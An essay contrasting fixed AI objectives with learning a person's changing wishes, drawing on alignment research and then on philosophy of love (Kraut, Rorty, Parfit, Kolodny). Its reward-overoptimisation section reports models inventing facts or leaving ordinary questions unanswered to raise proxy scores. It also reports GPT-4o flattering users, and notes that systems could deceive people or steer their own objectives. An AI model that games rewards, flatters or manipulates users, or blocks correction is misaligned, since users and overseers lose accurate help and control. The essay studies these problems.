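# Learning a person's changing wishes instead of optimising a fixed objective

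## What is the difference between a fixed objective and a person's changing wishes?

An AI system that acts for someone needs some account of what that person wants. Its designers can write the account down once, as a measure the system tries to maximise, or they can build the system to keep learning what the person wants as the person changes. The choice between these designs is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to people's wishes and values. It also involves an older philosophical question about how much authority a person's earlier wishes have over that person later.

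In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with the example of a user named Alice. Because of health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot honour both requests. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which one it should follow, and explaining their disagreement requires separating a few terms that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech.

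### Preferences, values and rewards

A preference, or "wish" in everyday language, is a person's ranking of options at a given time. When Alice first sets up her assistant, she ranks a salad above a burger. When she later asks for fast food, she ranks the burger first. Her values are the broader concerns behind these rankings, such as her health, the pleasure of eating, and running her own life. One value can support hundreds of preferences, and two values can favour opposite rankings of the same options, which may be what happens to Alice.

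A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action. In the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The goal is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of rewards over all the steps. For Alice's assistant, R might assign 1 to a delivered salad and 0 to a delivered burger. R is the same at every step, so if Alice changes her mind halfway through, the assistant still gets 1 for a salad and 0 for a burger.

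Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as clicks, approval ratings or, for Alice, calories per order. A system that pursues a proxy hard can do damage even when the person's wishes don't change. Minimising calories could fail Alice on the first day by steering her to low-calorie meals that are bad for her. A perfectly accurate record of her first-day preferences would fail her only if those preferences later changed.

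Instead of relying on a measure written down in advance, a system that uses value learning uses a person's choices, words or corrections to infer what they want. The result becomes part of a user model, the system's estimate of what the person wants, believes and is likely to do. A learned objective can still be fixed, since a system can learn Alice's preferences carefully in one month and then optimise that snapshot for years.

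### How a system learns what someone wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that produces a high total reward. The assistant records what Alice orders over some weeks, assumes that her orders nearly maximise some total reward, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. It can then use that function to choose meals in situations it has never seen her face.

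Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train the language models behind chatbots, uses comparisons instead. A person, usually a paid annotator, looks at two answers from the model and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a program that predicts a score for any answer and tends to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. An assistant that Alice installs has therefore learned a good deal about what other people like before it learns anything about her.

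Words and corrections give more direct evidence of a person's wishes than past choices do. Alice's instruction to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food could not be learned from a record of her past meals. Words can still be ambiguous, since "unhealthy" might mean salty, sugary or fried, but corrections help to clarify them. If Alice cancels an order that the assistant has just placed, the cancellation is evidence that she would rather stop it, and the assistant can revise its estimate of what she meant.

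None of these methods works without an assumption about how preferences show up in behaviour. People slip, hurry and misclick, so a system that took every choice at face value would learn nonsense. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common choice model in machine learning and alignment. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the person prefers an outcome. For two options, A and B, this comes to

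P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, and b is how reliably the person chooses the option they prefer. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and as b grows the choice approaches certainty. Suppose that b = 1 and a salad is worth 1 more to Alice than a burger. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, she picks the salad with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. She picks the burger the other 27% of the time, so a single burger order is quite likely even if nothing about her has changed.

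Value learning uses the formula in reverse. If Alice chose salad on 73% of occasions and b is 1, the system infers a utility difference of 1. If b is 2, the same record implies a difference of 0.5, because the record determines only the product of b and the utility difference. Researchers have extended the model from actions to direct comparisons, reward functions that people state, and sentences, treating each as a choice among the things the person might have done or said.

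The formula can account for occasional lapses, but it mistakes a bad habit for a preference. For any positive b, it assumes that a person chooses the preferred option more than half the time. Someone who gives in to a doughnut on most evenings therefore counts as preferring doughnuts, whatever they resolved that morning. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that assumes good play could watch an unskilled chess player and conclude that the player is trying to lose.

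### Static and dynamic alignment

Suppose Alice's assistant has learned her first-day preferences correctly. It might still have picked up either of two goals. *Static vs dynamic alignment*, an essay from a research project with the Oxford Future Impact Group, separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose someone asks for "the plant with the most flowers on the table". On the *de re* (about the thing) reading, the phrase refers to one particular plant, which happens to fit the description. On the *de dicto* (about what is said) reading, it refers to whichever plant fits. If somebody then adds a plant with twice as many flowers, the person still wants the old plant on the *de re* reading but wants the new one on the *de dicto* reading.

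"What Alice wants" can be read in the same two ways. An assistant with static alignment pursues the particular things she wanted when it was trained, such as salads and no fast food, while one with dynamic alignment pursues whatever she wants now. The essay's example is Pax, a babysitting system that parents first ask to stop their children's arguments. The parents later decide that constructive arguments are good for the children. A static Pax keeps breaking up the arguments, but a dynamic Pax checks what the parents currently want and lets some of them continue.

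Until the parents change their minds, both versions of Pax behave alike. The essay argues that this makes testing awkward, because a developer can tell which kind of system training has produced only by convincing the system that people's wishes have changed and then watching what it does. It also argues that training is more likely to produce static alignment, because the target doesn't change. Training for dynamic alignment would have to reward the system for serving desire A, then only B, then only C, until it learned to follow whichever desire is current. The essay supports these claims with plausibility arguments, not evidence from trained systems. Carroll and colleagues support the broader point that static targets are the norm, observing that existing alignment techniques generally model human preferences with a single, unchanging reward function.

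On balance the essay favours dynamic alignment, partly because a personal assistant with a fixed purpose would soon be obsolete. It makes an exception for goals that people would want to change only for dangerous or immoral reasons. Alice's case shows that the exception may need to be wider. Her first request was for a static rule. She foresaw that she would ask for fast food and told the assistant to refuse, so an assistant that simply follows her latest wish would fail to do what she first asked. *De dicto* alignment means doing what Alice wants, but that settles her case only after someone has decided how a wish about her future wishes should count.

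### Three kinds of change

Suppose that in March the assistant's user model ranks salad above burgers for Alice, and by June the order has reversed. Three different histories could explain the change.

Alice may want something different. Perhaps she cares less about her health than she did and more about eating with her friends. Or her wants may be the same while her beliefs have changed. She values her health as much as ever, but her doctor has told her that the alarming test result was a mistake. A third possibility is that only the assistant's estimate of what she wants has changed. By "unhealthy" she always meant sugary, but the assistant interpreted it as fatty until she had corrected it half a dozen times.

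The assistant should respond differently to each of these histories. If the doctor's news changed Alice's beliefs, then different news should reverse her ranking again, whereas a new fondness for company would remain despite that news. If the assistant has only corrected its own error, it has no reason to treat Alice as fickle.

Current techniques do a poor job of separating what a person wants from what she believes. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique returns when applied to her current judgments. If the technique were applied to the same person 80 years apart, it would almost certainly return two different functions. The output mixes preferences with beliefs, moods, biases and appetite, since all of these affect her judgments, so the researchers refer to her "cognitive state" instead of her preferences. They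 doubt that every shift in this mixture should count as a change in what someone wants. For example, a person who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten it has less appetite, but her general preference for breakfast has not changed.

Separating the ingredients would still leave hard choices. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that her favourite burger is harmless. The assistant could value the burger as she does, or as she would if she knew the truth. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that scores itself by what the user believes may gain by deceiving her, which is one reason to use correct beliefs instead. But then somebody has to decide which beliefs are correct, and letting an assistant or its makers decide would give them considerable power, even if the subject is only diet, and more so if it is politics or religion.

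The word "dynamic" also has another meaning that is easy to confuse with these. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* concerns AI systems whose own aims change fundamentally during their lifetimes, and argues that there is a substantial probability that artificial general intelligence would be like this. It proposes a higher-level function that guides the system's developing aims towards an equilibrium in which its behaviour fits human values. That problem would remain even if Alice wanted salad every day for the rest of her life. A dynamically aligned assistant, by contrast, can keep the single aim of doing what Alice wants while its estimate of what she wants changes.

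### Whether preferences are the right target

Static and dynamic alignment both assume that an aligned system is one that satisfies preferences, and differ only over when those preferences are held. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Micah Carroll, the first author of the paper with Alice in it, call this outlook "preferentist" and reject it. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. Some values may also be impossible to compare on a common scale. If Alice cannot say how much health a dinner with friends is worth, a reward function that assigns a number to each contains a trade-off that did not come from her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reserve reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

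They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of its role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in them. The assistant would then have to ask what a good assistant does when someone reverses a standing instruction. It might remind Alice of what she said before, ask whether she means it and then place the order. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran also hold that people form preferences through interaction, including with adaptive technology. But they treat alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop, which keeps preferences central and gives the system a part in shaping them.

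The objection is a strong argument against treating a learned reward function as a final account of what Alice wants, but a weaker reason to stop learning about her. An assistant that follows the standards of its role must still find out what Alice is asking for and whether she has thought about it, and it will do so through the same fallible inferences from her choices and words. An agreement about what good assistants do can also become as out of date as a reward function, and someone will have to notice when it has.

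## What goes wrong when a system optimises a fixed stand-in for what someone wants?

A fixed objective can leave out something Alice cares about, as the calorie count did, or become outdated when she changes, as an accurate record of her first-day preferences would. These two faults can cause different amounts of harm when a capable system strongly optimises the objective.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how this happens to proxies used to train models. Early in training, answers with high proxy scores tend to be better answers. Later the model moves towards kinds of answer unlike those the proxy learned from, and their scores mostly track superficial signs of quality. Errors in a proxy cause this problem when they favour the behaviour that optimisation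 finds, but not all errors do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every option correctly, so choosing the top-ranked option does no harm.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Suppose Alice also lets the assistant plan her ten free hours a week, with a hours for exercise and b hours for friends, and that the true value of a week to her is ln a + ln b. Each extra hour of an activity is then worth less than the one before, and a week with almost no time for one of them is extremely bad. The best plan is five hours of each, worth 3.22.

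Now suppose the assistant's proxy counts only exercise. If Alice starts with two hours of exercise and eight with friends, her week is worth 2.77. Moving hours from friends to exercise helps her at first, and the value peaks at five hours each. At eight hours of exercise the value is back to 2.77, but the proxy is still rising, so the assistant continues. The week is worth −2.30 at 9.99 hours of exercise and −6.91 at 9.9999 hours, and its value falls without limit as her time with friends approaches zero.

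In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the person's utility rises continuously with every attribute. Resources are scarce, as Alice's hours are, so the only possible states s of the world are those where C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute. The person gives a robot (any AI agent) a proxy that rises with only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot maximises that proxy.

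If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. The robot takes Alice's last minutes with friends because she could spend them exercising, not out of ill will towards her friendships.

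An attribute's lowest value might be tolerable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the loss of utility has no limit. For every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. Compactness is necessary because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxies.

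The theorem assumes a robot that never stops optimising, and a cap of five hours on exercise would have made Alice's proxy harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes tends to produce catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. Writing a safe objective would take an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount similarly avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

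### Repairing the proxy with updates

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. In the worst case, the robot greatly reduces an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

Updates help if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces attributes missing from the proxy only when doing so increases the proxy. The person should then choose a proxy that counts the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource used. For Alice, the sensitivities are 1/a for exercise and 1/b for time with friends. With two hours of exercise and eight with friends, they are 0.5 and 0.125, so the proxy should count exercise. With five hours of each,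 they are equal, and she should stop the assistant.

The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the robot must change the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. If the assistant moves one hour a week and Alice looks every week, she can stop at 3.22. If it rearranges her whole schedule before she looks, she may end up at −2.30. The robot must also leave her able to change its objective. The proof also assumes diminishing returns and that the person can tell which attributes matter most at the moment, which is hard to do.

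Alice's utility function never changes in this theorem. She still needs to update the proxy because the assistant's work changes which activity she has too little of. So even a person whose wishes stay constant would have a reason to keep correcting the system.

### When a correct objective goes stale

Suppose instead that the assistant counts both activities and has the weights right. Alice's week is worth 0.8 ln a + 0.2 ln b, and the best plan is eight hours of exercise and two with friends. Then her weights swap to 0.2 and 0.8. Under the new weights, the old plan is worth 0.97, while the best plan, two hours of exercise and eight with friends, is worth 1.80. She loses 0.83 a week if the assistant keeps following the old weights, and a more capable assistant following them would not increase that loss.

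The loss has a limit because the old plan kept some time for everything that mattered to her. With logarithmic values like these, the best share of the hours for each activity equals its weight. If the old weights are w and the new ones are v, the loss is

loss = Σ vᵢ ln(vᵢ / wᵢ)

Even if Alice came to care only about her friends, she would lose ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, a week under the old plan. A proxy that omits friends gives them a weight of zero, so her loss under the formula has no upper limit.

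The limit on the loss depends on the old weights. If the weight on friends had started at 0.001, the loss could have reached 6.91. A stale objective can also omit something the person has since come to care about, such as a child born after the assistant learned her preferences. Small losses also add up. At 0.83 a week, Alice loses about 43 in a year.

Language models trained on human feedback can become outdated in the same way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on one snapshot of a person's choices may fail to predict that person's later decisions. *Controllable AI* (2026) says that penalising a model for moving too far from a trusted earlier version, a common safeguard, limits how far the model drifts but does not correct an outdated reward. It also cites experiments in which a standard training method did worse as preferences changed, while giving less weight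 to older data kept the losses bounded.

### Engagement as a proxy for what people want to see

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this proxy against what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

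Participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so it was meeting its objective. Engagement was a fair guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one in politics, where people often respond to things they would rather not see.

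Asking people what they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by readers' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents hardly changed. The re-ranking drew on only about twenty tweets per person. The study also covered a single moment, so it can't show what years of either feed would do.

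*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users of the same platform, now called X, with those in their feeds in September and October 2024. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those expressed by the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication Republicans' values had a slight positive correlation with the amplified ones. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible, since people often reply in order to disagree and X gives predicted replies far more weight than likes. They have not yet tested that explanation causally.

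### Over-optimised reward models

Laboratory studies can measure the gap between proxy and true reward directly. Researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, train a smaller proxy on its choices, and optimise a language model against the proxy. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the gold reward first rises and then falls as the language model moves away from its starting point (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

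Recent results are less dramatic but still show a large gap between proxy and true reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against proxies built on open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to a penalty on moving too far from the starting model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained on surface features of its answers raised its proxy reward from −0.5 to +1.7, while its true reward stayed near zero.

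Wang and colleagues also found that training on two equally accurate proxies can produce opposite faults. Both proxies agreed with the gold reward on about 80% of new comparisons, and neither included fact-checking. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. They had already done so in 83% to 95% of tests before this training, so the training strengthened an existing habit. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained on it invented much less, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

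Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain grows slowly with more data, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrained the proxy. This reduced over-optimisation, although the improvement slowed after three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, which makes sense because the gold model's preferences never changed. If a person's wishes had changed, some of the old comparisons would be misleading, and keeping them all could make an out-of-date proxy worse.

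### The case for a fixed objective

A system with a fixed objective is easier to predict and check. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, says that clear rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot and the model harder to manipulate. It also says that rules have drawbacks, and Anthropic has moved away from its earlier list of standalone principles because it wants Claude to use judgment in new situations.

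Investigators can also examine a written reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", so OpenAI removed it. By then the habit had spread to answers given without the personality, and a new model had started training.

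Learning continuously from users can make a system worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, with a reward that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and encourage their anger and impulses, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. The ratings were more recent evidence of what users liked, but they were also a proxy, and in this case the older signal was more reliable.

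A system that learns its objective while acting may also steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker scores 10 and success as a doctor scores 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can secure the higher-scoring goal by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call learning "uninfluenceable" if the objective depends only on facts outside the system's control. An objective fixed in advance meets that standard, though a system could still manipulate the person it serves to raise its score.

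These arguments support fixed limits better than a fixed quantity to maximise. A rule against ordering food that Alice is allergic to can stay in place for years without pushing the other things she cares about to their minimum, because the assistant can satisfy the rule and then attend to them. Updating the objective also depends on a fixed rule, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution works only if the robot never interferes with the person's ability to change its objective.

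## Can an attachment stay constant and still change with the person?

Friends and lovers can fail each other much as an assistant would fail Alice by following an old record of her wishes. Philosophers of love have long asked whether an attachment can last as a person changes and still respond to those changes. In an example from Amélie Rorty, Louis loves Ella for her crisp playing of Scarlatti's keyboard music. If her playing is his reason for loving her, his love should end when she stops, or move to Gloria if Gloria plays Scarlatti better. But if none of Ella's traits is his reason, his love seems to have nothing to do with who she is, and he could as easily have loved anyone else.

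Most people would like a lover to have good reasons for choosing them, and to stay when those reasons change. Wong (2025), in *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, calls the first the selectivity of love and the second its constancy. Jollimore (2023), in *Should We Want to Be Loved Unconditionally and Forever?*, quotes Neil Delaney's blunt version of the conflict: you want your lover to go on loving you if you become a schmuck, but you also want a lover who would never love a schmuck.

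Emotion Researcher's *Does True Love Need To Be Unconditional?* sets out a common argument that true love can't rest on a person's features, because anyone with the same features could then replace them, and nobody can. The argument may conflate several questions, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) separates why someone loves a person, why they love that person and not another, and why the love should continue after both of them have changed. Ella's piano playing might explain why Louis fell in love with her without giving him a reason to stay after she gives it up.

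### Love that works like a name

In 1974 Robert Nozick observed that people may come to love someone for their characteristics, but they love the person and don't switch to somebody who scores higher on those characteristics. He found this puzzling. Robert Kraut, in *Love De Re* (1986), explained it by comparing love with proper names.

The comparison relies on Saul Kripke's view that a name's history determines whom it refers to. Many earlier philosophers thought that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Suppose John believes only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Gödel actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. The description fits Schmidt, yet on Kripke's view John is still talking about Gödel when he uses the name, because Gödel's parents gave it to him, other people learned it from them, and a chain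 of speakers passed it on to John. Kripke called such a name a rigid designator, meaning that it refers to the same individual in every possible situation where that individual exists, however different he might be there. A word like "stapler", by contrast, seems to apply to anything that fits the description.

Kraut thinks that love attaches to a person the way a name does. Louis may have noticed Ella because of her playing, but once he loves her, his love doesn't pass to a similar woman with a different history. His love is *de re*, in the same sense as in the example of the plant with the most flowers, because he loves one particular person and not whoever fits a description. If he would be just as content with anyone else who plays as well, he loves the playing and not Ella.

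*Love and History* (Grau, 2010) defends this account by separating the grounds of love from its object. People first picked out water by its surface characteristics, but the word "water" refers to the substance itself, H₂O. Likewise, Ella's playing can draw Louis to her without being what he loves.

Kraut thought that such love could end. "Every love has its limits," he wrote, just as every name can lose its use. Grau admits that the analogy is strained here. A name may fall out of use because nobody needs it, or come to refer to something else, as "Santa Claus" probably did when it shifted from a saint to a fictional figure, and neither is much like falling out of love. Wong adds that history cannot be undone, so if a shared past justifies Louis's love, it is hard to see how that justification could ever end. Kraut's theory therefore identifies whom Louis loves but is little help in deciding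 when he should stop.

### Rorty's dynamically permeable love

Rorty first wrote *The Historicity of Psychological Attitudes* (1986) as a response to Kraut, and the two essays appeared in the same volume of *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*. Her subtitle, *Love Is Not Love Which Alters Not When It Alteration Finds*, reverses Shakespeare's line in praise of love that doesn't alter. She begins with a Yeats poem about a woman who wants to be loved for herself and not for her yellow hair, and she agrees with the poet that only God could love her that way. She thinks people who ask to be loved for themselves are really worried about whether the love will last.

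She thinks the best kind of love is "dynamically permeable". It is permeable because the lover is "changed by loving and changed by truthful perception of the friend". It is dynamic because each change leads to others. Once loving Ella has changed Louis, he sees her differently and so loves her differently. That alters how they treat each other, which changes Ella and gives Louis something new to perceive.

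At first Louis admires how Ella plays Scarlatti. Over time he comes to value things he would once have overlooked, such as the sequence of her moods and the way she sits still, head bent, listening to music. By then he would not leave her for Gloria, however well Gloria plays. His devotion has also changed, and Rorty thinks it should. He would be a lunatic to love Ella at 60 exactly as he did at 20, and if an accident had mangled her hands, it would be cruel to keep loving her for her playing.

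Rorty identifies love by its history, meaning how two people have responded to and changed each other, so no single feeling that Louis has at one moment amounts to love. She calls this "historicity". Louis and Ella may change each other so much that they can no longer live together, but Rorty does not treat that as proof that their love was weak.

Rorty also warns that rigid constancy can trap the person who is loved. If Louis wants above all for his love to stay the same, the surest way is to keep Ella the same, so he may discourage her from making new friends or giving up the piano. Rorty describes the pathological form of this wish as an attempt to control and bind the friend.

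Unchecked responsiveness can end in shared delusion. Suppose Ella wrongly comes to believe that other pianists are plotting against her. Louis has learned to see the world as she does, so he starts to believe in the plot too, and his agreement makes her more certain. They are responding to each other without perceiving each other truthfully.

This is why Rorty wants friends to be wiser than a rock, which stays the same whatever happens to Ella, or a chameleon, which changes colour with its surroundings. Neither can judge whether a change is good for her. Rorty's ideal includes changes that help both people to flourish, so a good friend has to welcome some changes and resist others. For example, Louis might encourage Ella to retire from concerts but still refuse to believe in the plot.

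### Whom Louis loves and how he loves her

Grau thinks Rorty's criticisms don't apply to Kraut because she uses "rigid" differently. For Kraut, rigid love is love for a particular person. Rorty attacks blind love, which would survive any change in Ella, and static love, in which the lover wants her never to change. Kraut's remark about limits rules out blind love, and his theory doesn't require static love. Someone who loves Ella herself can let her change, while someone who loves her only for a collection of traits has more reason to want her to stay as she is, since any change might remove what he loves.

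Grau also argues that wanting to be loved for oneself is different from wanting love to last. A man who falls in love with a month left to live may accept that the relationship will be short and still care whether his lover loves him or merely his skill at croquet. This seems a decisive reply to Rorty's claim that worries about the object of love are really worries about whether love will last.

Louis can love Ella, who has moods, habits and a past, without loving either a list of traits or a person stripped of all of them. This answers a critic who might ask what is left of Ella to love once her traits are set aside. It follows Kripke's account of ordinary objects, in which a table is the thing that is wooden and brown, not a bundle of those qualities or a featureless thing hidden behind them.

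Which person Louis loves is therefore a separate question from how he loves her. Kraut addresses the first question, and Rorty is at her best on the second. Louis can love Ella and nobody else for forty years while almost everything about how he loves her changes.

### A perfect copy

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a harder case. He imagines falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses a machine to make an exact copy of herself, which he calls her Replica. Parfit claims that, on the best conception of love, he ought to love the Replica too, and that only bad reasons could stop him.

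The Replica is a more serious rival to Mary than Gloria or an identical twin. A twin shares no past with Mary's lover. The Replica has what Parfit calls quasi-memories, which are just like memories except that the events may have happened to someone else. She would laugh at the same private jokes as Mary and remember the same quarrels. If a shared past matters only because it helps two people get on now, the Replica's quasi-memories are as good as Mary's memories.

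Grau suspects that Rorty's appeal to history has this weakness, because Rorty seems to value the past for what it makes possible later. Kraut's lover has a simpler reason to refuse the Replica, which is that only Mary lived through the events the Replica seems to remember.

Parfit could reply that this is the very fact whose importance he denies. Grau treats attachment to particular people as a basic part of human life, neither rational nor irrational, much like people's concern for their own survival. He does not try to refute Parfit from a deeper principle. He also borrows Mark Johnston's argument that anyone who says attachments must be justified by how much better they make the world is relying on a concern for the world that has no further justification either. This shows that Louis need not feel irrational for refusing a copy of Ella, but it gives someone who sides with Parfit no reason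 to change their mind.

Some people do side with Parfit. Grau and Pury (2013), in *Attitudes Towards Reference and Replaceability*, put the Gödel story to 162 people. Kripke's answer, that John is talking about Gödel, was given by 96, and the other 66 thought he was talking about Schmidt. The participants then imagined a perfect copy replacing someone they loved, with the original painlessly destroyed, and rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it would be to feel the same about the copy. Those who agreed with Kripke averaged 2.5, and the others averaged 3.3.

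People's intuitions therefore seem to link names and love as Kraut did, but the link is weak, since views about names accounted for only about 4% of the variation in these ratings. Both averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so even those who chose Schmidt were mostly reluctant to treat the copy as they had treated the original. For acquaintances and shoes, the two groups did not differ significantly. The results only show which intuitions tend to go together, so they can't settle whether Parfit or Kraut is right.

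### When there is reason to stay

Niko Kolodny's *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) gives a reason that Kraut did not for continuing to love someone. Kolodny argues that the relationship itself justifies love, so my reason for loving someone is that she is my daughter, my friend, or the woman with whom I have made my life. Apart from family ties, the relationship must be an ongoing pattern of mutual concern with a history. A stranger who plays the piano better has no such history with Louis.

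Kolodny can also explain how love may rightly end even though the person is still the same individual. He imagines a respected historian who devotes himself to denying the Holocaust. The historian and his wife still care deeply about each other, but she can no longer respect him or see him as her equal. Kolodny thinks she is justified in ceasing to love him because he no longer has the place he had in their relationship.

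Wong raises several objections to the view that mutual concern justifies love. The view seems to make love unjustified at the start, before the relationship exists. Kolodny replies that friendly dealings can gradually give rise to concern, but people also have friendly dealings with salespeople. The condition is too broad, since teachers and students may care about each other for years without having grounds for love. It is also too narrow, because someone whose love goes unreturned still has better grounds for loving a kind person than a mean one. These objections count more against treating the relationship as the only reason for love than against the claim that two people's life together gives each of them a reason to stay.

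Jollimore gives a person's traits a larger role but adds a commitment to keep looking for them. He compares lovers with readers. Some people finish every book they start, so you learn nothing about a book from the fact that they finished it. Others stop once they are fairly sure a book won't be worth the effort, so you learn more from their choices. A lover who would stay with anyone, whatever happened, resembles the reader who finishes everything. But someone with no commitment would hardly ever finish a book, since every book has dull stretches.

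For Jollimore, a lover commits to staying open to the other person's good qualities, including new ones, even when appreciating them takes effort. This is close to what Louis does when he learns to love the way Ella listens. Past qualities count too. Ella's playing can still be a reason for loving her after she has lost the ability to play, just as the ruins of the Acropolis are more moving to someone who knows how beautiful it once was.

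Kieran Setiya objects that it would not be irrational to keep loving his wife if she lost all her admirable qualities, or even if he discovered that she had never had them. Jollimore doubts that anyone could be that mistaken. If Louis were wrong about everything he admired in Ella, it would be hard to say he had ever loved her, because he would not have known her at all. This reply works for total error, but most errors about other people are partial. Louis might be right about Ella's kindness and wrong about her happiness, and Jollimore gives no rule for how much Louis could get wrong and still love *her*.

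Jollimore also thinks some acts, such as torture and genocide, make a person unworthy of love. Lesser wrongs should change love but need not end it, since a lover sees them as part of a whole life in which the other person may still make amends. He defends a commitment that is strong but defeasible, meaning that sufficiently good reasons can override it, and he doubts there is a general answer to how strong it should be. His view is less precise than a rule, but it fits the historian's wife better than a promise to stay whatever happens, and it would not let Louis leave the first time Ella played badly.

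### A shared past and future

Wong accepts Rorty's view that the reasons for love change over time, but makes two objections to her account. First, nothing ensures that two people will change in compatible ways. Louis might lose interest in Ella's moods even though she has not changed. Second, if he does learn to love her moods, Gloria might have the same moods and express them better. Gloria could even share Ella's ability to change in step with Louis.

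The first objection matters less than Wong suggests. Rorty never promises that permeable love will last, and Louis and Ella's changes are not independent, since each partly responds to the other. The second objection succeeds against Rorty's account on its own. If only a changing set of traits keeps Louis with Ella, someone else could in principle have a better set. Kraut can answer this objection, because on his account Louis came to appreciate those moods by loving Ella, and he still loves Ella rather than the moods.

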